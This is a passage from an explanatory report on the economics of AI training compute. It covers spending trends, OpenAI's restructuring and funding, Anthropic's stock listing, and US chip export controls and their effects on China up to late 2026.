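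The curve is very flat, so each further improvement costs several times more than the last. It is also smooth, so a laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. A laboratory can't schedule new ideas, but it can rent ten times the compute if it has enough money, so money became the limiting input. However, investors can't use the formula to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring or whether customers will pay for them.

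### How much of the compute trend is spending

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5×, although the rates cover different periods and the match is probably partly luck.

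The growth in training costs partly reflects longer runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. In a separate analysis of 38 models, Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5× yearly growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5× yearly growth in what developers spend per month of training.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
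|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 24% |
| Length of runs | 1.4× | 20% |
| Spending per month of training | 2.5× | 55% |
| All three multiplied | 5.2× | 100% |

(The factors multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. They miss 100% by rounding.)

Counting chips instead of dollars gives nearly the same result. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and training time 1.53×. These multiply to 3.65×, below the 4.17× annual growth in compute, because different models are missing different data. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year. More chips and longer runs account for about 73% of the growth in compute, close to the share of about 76% for spending when counting dollars.

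The cost estimates are less certain than the compute estimates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown only 2.4× a year since 2016. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record training cost over time and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about 2× a year. Developers publish little about their costs, so the database may lack the most expensive recent runs. If costs grew only 2× a year, spending would account for about 43% of a fivefold yearly growth in compute. Performance per dollar would have had to grow 2.5× a year, much faster than the 1.49× that Epoch AI measured.

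If developers had kept spending on the largest training runs at its 2020 level, cheaper computation would have raised training compute six- to elevenfold by 2026, depending on whether performance per dollar grew 1.35× or 1.49× a year. Epoch AI puts the actual rise at about 10,000-fold. Most of the growth therefore came from decisions by a handful of companies to spend more. They might not have made those decisions if chips had stopped improving, so the two factors are not fully independent. These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model, which accounts for a minority of laboratories' R&D spending on compute, according to a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

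### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to ensure artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit everyone. It defines AGI as an autonomous system that is better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it then thought progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. It raised $137 million in cash from donors, along with credits and discounts from cloud companies.

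Emails from the time support this account. OpenAI (2024) published them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was suing it. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and a co-creator of AlexNet, told Musk that massive clusters were well worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas.

By June 2017 Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that large clusters had previously only let laboratories run more experiments at the same time, but engineers could now join hundreds of GPUs to run a single experiment a hundred times bigger without taking much longer. OpenAI had seen the effect in its program for the video game Dota 2, where each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores. In July he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus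 running expenses. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially but thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

The same change ended a rough equality between universities and companies. Sutskever wrote that an academic laboratory could compete with Google as long as nobody could use many GPUs on one experiment, but that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. The earliest six models of 2010 in Epoch AI's list all came from universities, and the largest used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some ten billion times as much. A university can still study such models or invent new methods at small scale, but it can't pay for a training run of that size.

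### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. They and Elon Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, but the talks collapsed when Musk demanded majority ownership and control. In January 2018, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the people they were approaching had some interest in donating and a very strong interest in investing. Musk left the following month.

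In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and had decided to scale much faster than it first planned. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their money, and the non-profit would own any return beyond that. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

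Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI that July, as part of a partnership to build new supercomputing systems on its Azure cloud. OpenAI again gave the cost of computing power as its reason for taking the money. It planned to license its technology to Microsoft, because building its own product would have changed its focus. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that it would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019). But by 2020 OpenAI could not raise more money without showing that it could earn revenue, so it built its first product.

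### The 2025 recapitalisation and Anthropic's listing

By December 2024, OpenAI's 2019 structure had also become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, for investments of this size, needed conventional shares and fewer special terms. It proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would hold shares and do charitable work.

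The version of the recapitalisation that OpenAI completed in October 2025 kept the non-profit in control, with a stake worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the company had made several changes after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State officials therefore probably influenced who controls OpenAI. There is no sign that they influenced how much compute it buys, and OpenAI had said beforehand that the recapitalisation would let it raise the capital it needed.

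OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft at the same time. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI announced further changes that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). The Azure commitment alone is 25 times the $10 billion that OpenAI thought in 2019 it would have to raise to build AGI.

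Anthropic raised money on the stock market instead. Former OpenAI researchers had founded the company in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was developing AI safely. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, a price above its target range that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Private placements with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This total was over six times Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

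When Anthropic filed for the listing, eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* predicted that much of the money raised would go on compute. If so, some of it will probably return to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell chips or rent out access to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure and would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Public shareholders have not yet had to accept a costly delay, so nobody knows how they would react.

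### A forecast that compute growth would slow

In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) forecast that growth in compute would soon slow and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome three obstacles well enough to maintain this rate of growth: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It expected more specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which made great progress on a problem in biology without record amounts of compute. It therefore advised governments to concentrate on talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power.

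By the comparison that CSET itself chose, its forecast of a slowdown has been wrong for four years. Training compute had risen 600,000-fold over about eight years, or 5.3× a year, and it has grown 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI rechecked its own earlier estimate of about 4× a year up to 2022, found that the trend had held, and recommended a figure of 4× to 5×. CSET's forecast does better against OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold a year. Nobody sustained that rate.

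CSET was right that training was expensive and chips were scarce, but it underestimated how much companies would pay to get around both problems. Demand for chips soared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and suppliers responded. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. A company that expects billions in revenue can treat a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars as an ordinary investment, though the same sum would be absurd as a research grant. Altman told Stanford students that he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills (Fortune, 2024). CSET could not have known how well ChatGPT would sell, but it could have known that OpenAI had restructured three years earlier in order to spend billions on compute.

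The forecast may still come true, but later than predicted. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and eventually overtakes one who started earlier. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by increasing their monthly spending 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×. But they might not find enough chips. The computing power that the largest runs use at any moment already grows faster than the computing power of all AI chips sold, so these runs take up a growing share of the supply.

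### Did the bet come before the evidence?

OpenAI says a technical need led it to create the capped-profit company, but the dates leave room for doubt. It created the company ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, and Microsoft invested six months before. (Researchers at Baidu had reported power laws in 2017, mainly for the amount of training data.) AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, argued that OpenAI had no business model at all before ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E, and that its leaders trusted AGI to bring profits. The institute overlooks the product OpenAI released in 2020, but its argument fits 2019 well, when OpenAI openly hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to make a return.

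Sutskever's July 2017 email also shows how little the founders knew. He thought that robotics should be completely solved within three years and that hardware for deep learning would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. He also promised that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. None of these predictions came true. He correctly predicted that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, but an investor who judged him by the forecasts that could be checked first would have had little reason to believe him.

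Even so, the bet followed a technical change. Sutskever had ranked ideas above clusters only 16 months before his June 2017 email, and he gave reasons for changing his mind. Facebook had trained a large image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Google had used about a hundred times the usual compute to improve the design of a classifier, a task that normally took researchers a lot of time. These results showed that bigger runs were feasible and sometimes useful, but not that language models would keep improving through a further 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and showing that it needed more compute helps its case in court, so its later summaries deserve less weight than what Sutskever wrote in 2016 and 2017.

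Rivalry with Google also gave OpenAI a reason to scale before anyone had proved that scaling worked. The company estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs, and Sutskever wanted an overwhelming hardware advantage. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without dramatic action.

### What the reorganisation changed

Engineers learned to train one model on many chips, and a few founders and investors then bet that larger models would be better. The scaling laws came after that bet, and most of the money came only after ChatGPT had shown that people would use such models. If OpenAI had kept relying on donations, it could not have paid for its later models. But Musk had offered it a merger with Tesla and an immediate budget of a billion dollars, and Google already had far more chips. Some company would probably have trained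 very large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later.

The willingness to pay for training mainly affected how fast AI progressed, and there is little reason to think it changed how capable AI can eventually become. It also moved frontier research from universities to a few companies, and steered it towards general models that improved predictably with more money, because investors preferred them. Other kinds of progress, such as AlphaFold, cost less.

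Governance played almost no part in these decisions. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so a government that wanted to slow it could have capped what companies spent on each training run, although the cap would have had to apply to several companies at once. A cap would have been easier to impose in 2019, when OpenAI LP had about 100 employees and a small group of investors. OpenAI has since raised over $3 billion from individual investors in a single funding round, which it said also included the University of California's investment office. With Anthropic's shares now on the Nasdaq as well, many more people would lose money if governments slowed AI down.

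## United States export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy, though no government has capped what companies may spend on a training run. Its export controls either forbid the sale of listed chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as nearly all advanced chips do. Without that claim the rules would achieve little, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips.

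### The first rule and the chips that avoided it

The rule of 7 October 2022 applied only to chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Data exchange matters in training because the chips constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip at the time, reached both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later sold the H800, a version of its much faster H100 with connections slowed in the same way.

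The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the rule without asking for comments first. It defended this choice a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

In October 2023 BIS rewrote the definition. It replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties. It also covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. The new definition uses two quantities:

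- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number
- Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and join them in one package. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Exporters must notify BIS before selling these, and BIS can then require a licence.

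The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% above the limit. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion of these operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, or 1.3% below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, which is also below the limit of 3.2.

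| Chip | TPP | Density | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | free, slower connections | controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | free, slower connections | controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | free | free |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | controlled | controlled |

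The H20 is in effect a large, expensive H100 with most of its computing power disabled. The export thresholds did not count memory, however, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the original H100. Training depends mostly on computing power, while generating text with a finished model depends heavily on memory speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users, and it became more valuable once models began to reason at length before answering.

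A fixed limit also becomes stricter every year as chips improve. If the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's chips keeps growing 62% a year, a buyer still held to the 2023 limits will fall behind by another factor of four in three years.

### A worldwide quota that never applied

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the much broader AI diffusion rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the rationing systems of the First World War. A small group of allies would have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have received none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a cap on total TPP. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models.

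Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in force. BIS offered no replacement for the diffusion rule, but it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use. The quotas never affected a sale, although some companies had presumably begun to plan around them.

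### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip there. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August it arranged to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

The H200 followed in December. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit, and until then BIS had reviewed applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Trump announced that he would allow sales in return for a 25% payment, and from January 2026 BIS reviewed applications case by case. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* lists some of the conditions: exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough supply, Chinese buyers had to adopt compliance procedures, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States. Del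 Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6× to 3.54×. This 6.7-fold reduction equals the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's.

Hardly any H200s seem to have reached China legally in the following months. AI Central, a pseudonymous newsletter, writes that Chinese customs officers received orders that January to block them. The American conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, so a buyer could not satisfy both governments. The newsletter also writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had noted in February that Beijing could gain leverage by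 approving imports selectively. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions that Beijing made in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies had also gained access to the best chips by renting them abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling only computing capacity does not count as exporting to the customer. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company train models on them.

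This business was already large before the H20 dispute. In January 2025 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies were behind much of it. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* summarises a Financial Times report that Chinese companies moved steadily more training abroad after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans. Chinese law also kept some work in the country by barring the export of personal data.

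By May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought that Alibaba and ByteDance relied mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but Carnegie suspects they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. BIS had the power to restrict such renting through conditions on its export licences, but had not used it.

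The best-known estimate of how much of China's AI compute is rented comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigns for tighter controls. It puts the share at a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). ServerNews reports the underlying quantities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same calculating speed. China rents about 1 million out of 4.6 million in 2026, and the institute expects 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. The forecast was made before the new restrictions of November 2026.

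ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk estimated the overall share at more than a third. The lower figure probably reflects its new estimation method more than a decline in renting, since known capacity at the Malaysian and Indonesian sites that probably serve Chinese tenants grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

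### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the remote rental of advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule went on public display on 16 November and took effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November. Some news reports said it took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the later date.

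The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the exporter knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 H100s. At 16-bit precision, this is 750,000 trillion operations a second. A cluster of that size running for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 0.5% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A cluster below the threshold could therefore be used for research and to train small models, but not to train frontier models.

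Operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, because linked data centres count as one. A data centre also needs a licence if it begins to serve a large Chinese customer after buying its chips. Data centres that already served such a customer when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers.

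A second provision requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to forbidden buyers higher than normal. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

The rule has potentially major gaps. It exempts chips used only to run commercial recommender systems, which select what users see on shopping sites and social media. ChinaTalk believes that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the largest tenant at the two biggest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If BIS accepts companies' own accounts of how they use such sites, much of the largest rented supply could continue. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and BIS will judge applications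 one by one without published criteria.

The legal basis for controlling remote access is also doubtful. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this claim as a retroactive ban. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it lacked that power.

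### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

China could escape the controls entirely if it made enough good chips of its own, and Huawei has come closest to doing so. In 2025 its best chip, the Ascend 910C, combined two processors in one package and on paper almost matched an H100. But Chris McGuire, a former American official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei had probably stalled at 7 nanometres, a generation of manufacturing that TSMC reached in 2018. Without smaller transistors, Huawei has to gain speed by adding silicon and connecting more chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

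The difference in output is much larger. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million that American companies will make. Epoch AI estimates, according to ServerNews, that the combined computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

A shortage of memory, rather than of processors, probably limits Huawei's output of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that 20,000 a month would yield millions of Huawei processors. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies make too little of it, and Epoch AI considers this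 the main obstacle to higher output.

American export controls contributed to this shortage. On 2 December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The memory is difficult to make even with good equipment, so Chinese firms would have struggled to produce it anyway, but without the rule Huawei could have bought it from South Korea.

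Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers from Huawei. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so imports would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei chips. This reply is convincing as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, but it applies less to software. Most large Chinese companies still train with Nvidia's CUDA, but DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. That experience could make Huawei's chips easier for others to adopt.

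### How much compute China has

Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments has a reliable total for China's AI compute, and possibly nobody inside them does either. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One came from adding up every known source of chips, and the other from working backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Their agreement is reassuring, but the first estimate had a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress's later total of 4.6 million could be higher because of growth, a different method or both.

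Diverted chips are a major source of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, illegal imports would exceed China's legal purchases and domestic production combined.

The controls probably reduced China's compute substantially. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute at about 16 to 1. Some of this gap would exist without controls, because American companies have more money to spend, but Chinese companies have tried hard to buy more chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned every application without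 action, and that approval would have roughly doubled China's rented supply.

The controls also reduced the quality of available chips, mainly inside China, where companies could legally buy only weakened Nvidia chips or domestic ones. They still avoided domestic chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 family and cannot legally be exported to China. If he is right, determined developers could still use the best hardware by renting it or obtaining it illegally.

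The clearest effect of the controls is on where Chinese companies train their models. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia's cheap land and power would have attracted data centres anyway, but without the controls, Chinese companies would have had little reason to train their most important models abroad.

It's harder to say how much of the shortage inside China is due to Washington, because Beijing also discouraged companies from buying American chips. In early 2026 the United States was willing to license the H200, but sales were still zero, so American law was not the only barrier in those months, and perhaps not the main one. Without the earlier controls, though, Beijing might have welcomed the H200. It wanted domestic chips before 2022, but it had much more reason to insist on them after Washington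 showed that it could cut off supply.

### The same chip under opposite policies

The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, although the chip's specifications had not changed. A determinist could explain the restriction by pointing out that reasoning models had made the H20's fast memory more valuable, but this does not explain the reversal, because that reason was just as strong in July. The technical case for allowing the H200 is stronger, since Blackwell had replaced it as Nvidia's best chip. But BIS returned the applications for H200s in Southeast Asia while it was prepared to consider sales of the same chip to China.

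Bargaining better explains the 2026 rule on remote access. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, over suspected chip diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting late. Days before the new rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) then described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to announce its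 own regulation. A week later, ChinaTalk reports, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Chinese companies had already been renting chips for years, so the scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than the reasons for it.

Despite the interruptions, Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls. This fits Dafoe's view that choices and accidents matter most in the short term. As AI became more important to the economy and the military, it became harder for any administration to leave China's access to chips unrestricted. But companies that order chips or build data centres plan over months, so each reversal was decisive for them.

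### Who moved first

Governance first shaped hardware when Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the October 2022 rule. After that, influence ran in both directions. BIS rewrote its definition of controlled chips in response to the A800 and H800, Nvidia responded with the H20, and BIS spent years catching up with the growth of chip rental. The original rule was also a response to the rising value of AI chips, so neither view explains the whole sequence.

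Without the controls, ByteDance, Alibaba and others would probably have bought Nvidia's best chips in large numbers and installed most of them in China. Huawei would have had better manufacturing equipment and memory, but fewer customers with no alternative to its chips. How much difference the controls made depends on how strongly Beijing would have favoured domestic chips without them, which nobody can observe.

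The controls mainly affected how compute was distributed. Chip factories were often working at capacity, so many of the chips that China could not buy probably went to American companies instead. If so, the controls slowed Chinese developers without slowing progress at the frontier, and may even have helped the leading laboratories grow faster. The controls also influenced chip design, leading to the H20 and to the larger systems that Huawei builds from weaker chips.

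The effect on China's pace may grow once the November rule applies in full. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who expects the gap between its major releases to lengthen from about six months to more than a year if it loses all overseas compute. Zhipu's next model was already late by 26 November, but the rule had then been in force for only a week and existing providers still had months to apply for licences, so it can hardly have caused the whole delay. Nothing so far suggests a lasting limit on how capable Chinese systems can become. How much a chip shortage delays new models depends on how far better algorithms can make up for it.

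## Whether chip scarcity made Chinese algorithms better

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled the best American ones on several tests, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of just $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours, many people, including Jensen Huang, concluded that the export controls had failed. A stronger version of this view is that the controls backfired, because engineers who could not buy the best chips had to find better algorithms. If so, the controls did change the course of algorithmic progress, though not in the way American policymakers intended.

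### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. An AI laboratory's main inputs are chips, researchers and data, and the controls raised the price of chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute in China about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, a method that saves a given number of chip-hours is worth about 60% more to them.

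The value of a more efficient algorithm also depends on how much compute a laboratory buys. A method that cuts compute needs by a tenth saves $1 billion for a laboratory that spends $10 billion on compute, but $100 million for one that spends $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. American laboratories could therefore save more money with efficient algorithms, even though they paid less for each chip.

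Hicks's hypothesis also concerns the direction of research more than its total speed, since a researcher who works on saving chips is not working on something else. Most research on whether regulation induces innovation concerns environmental rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a well-known argument that good rules can lead firms to innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. It also cites a later review, which found that such rules can induce cleaner technology and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Cleaner technology reflects a change in the direction of research, but it does not show that engineers invented more in total.

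### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek trained V2 (May 2024) and V3 (December 2024) on the H800, Nvidia's export version of the H100, and built R1 on top of V3. Its technical reports describe its methods in unusual detail, so readers can consider whether DeepSeek adopted each one to work around a limit that the export rules imposed.

The largest saving came from sparse expert layers. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, for every token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek split most layers into many small networks called experts and trained a router to send each token to a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

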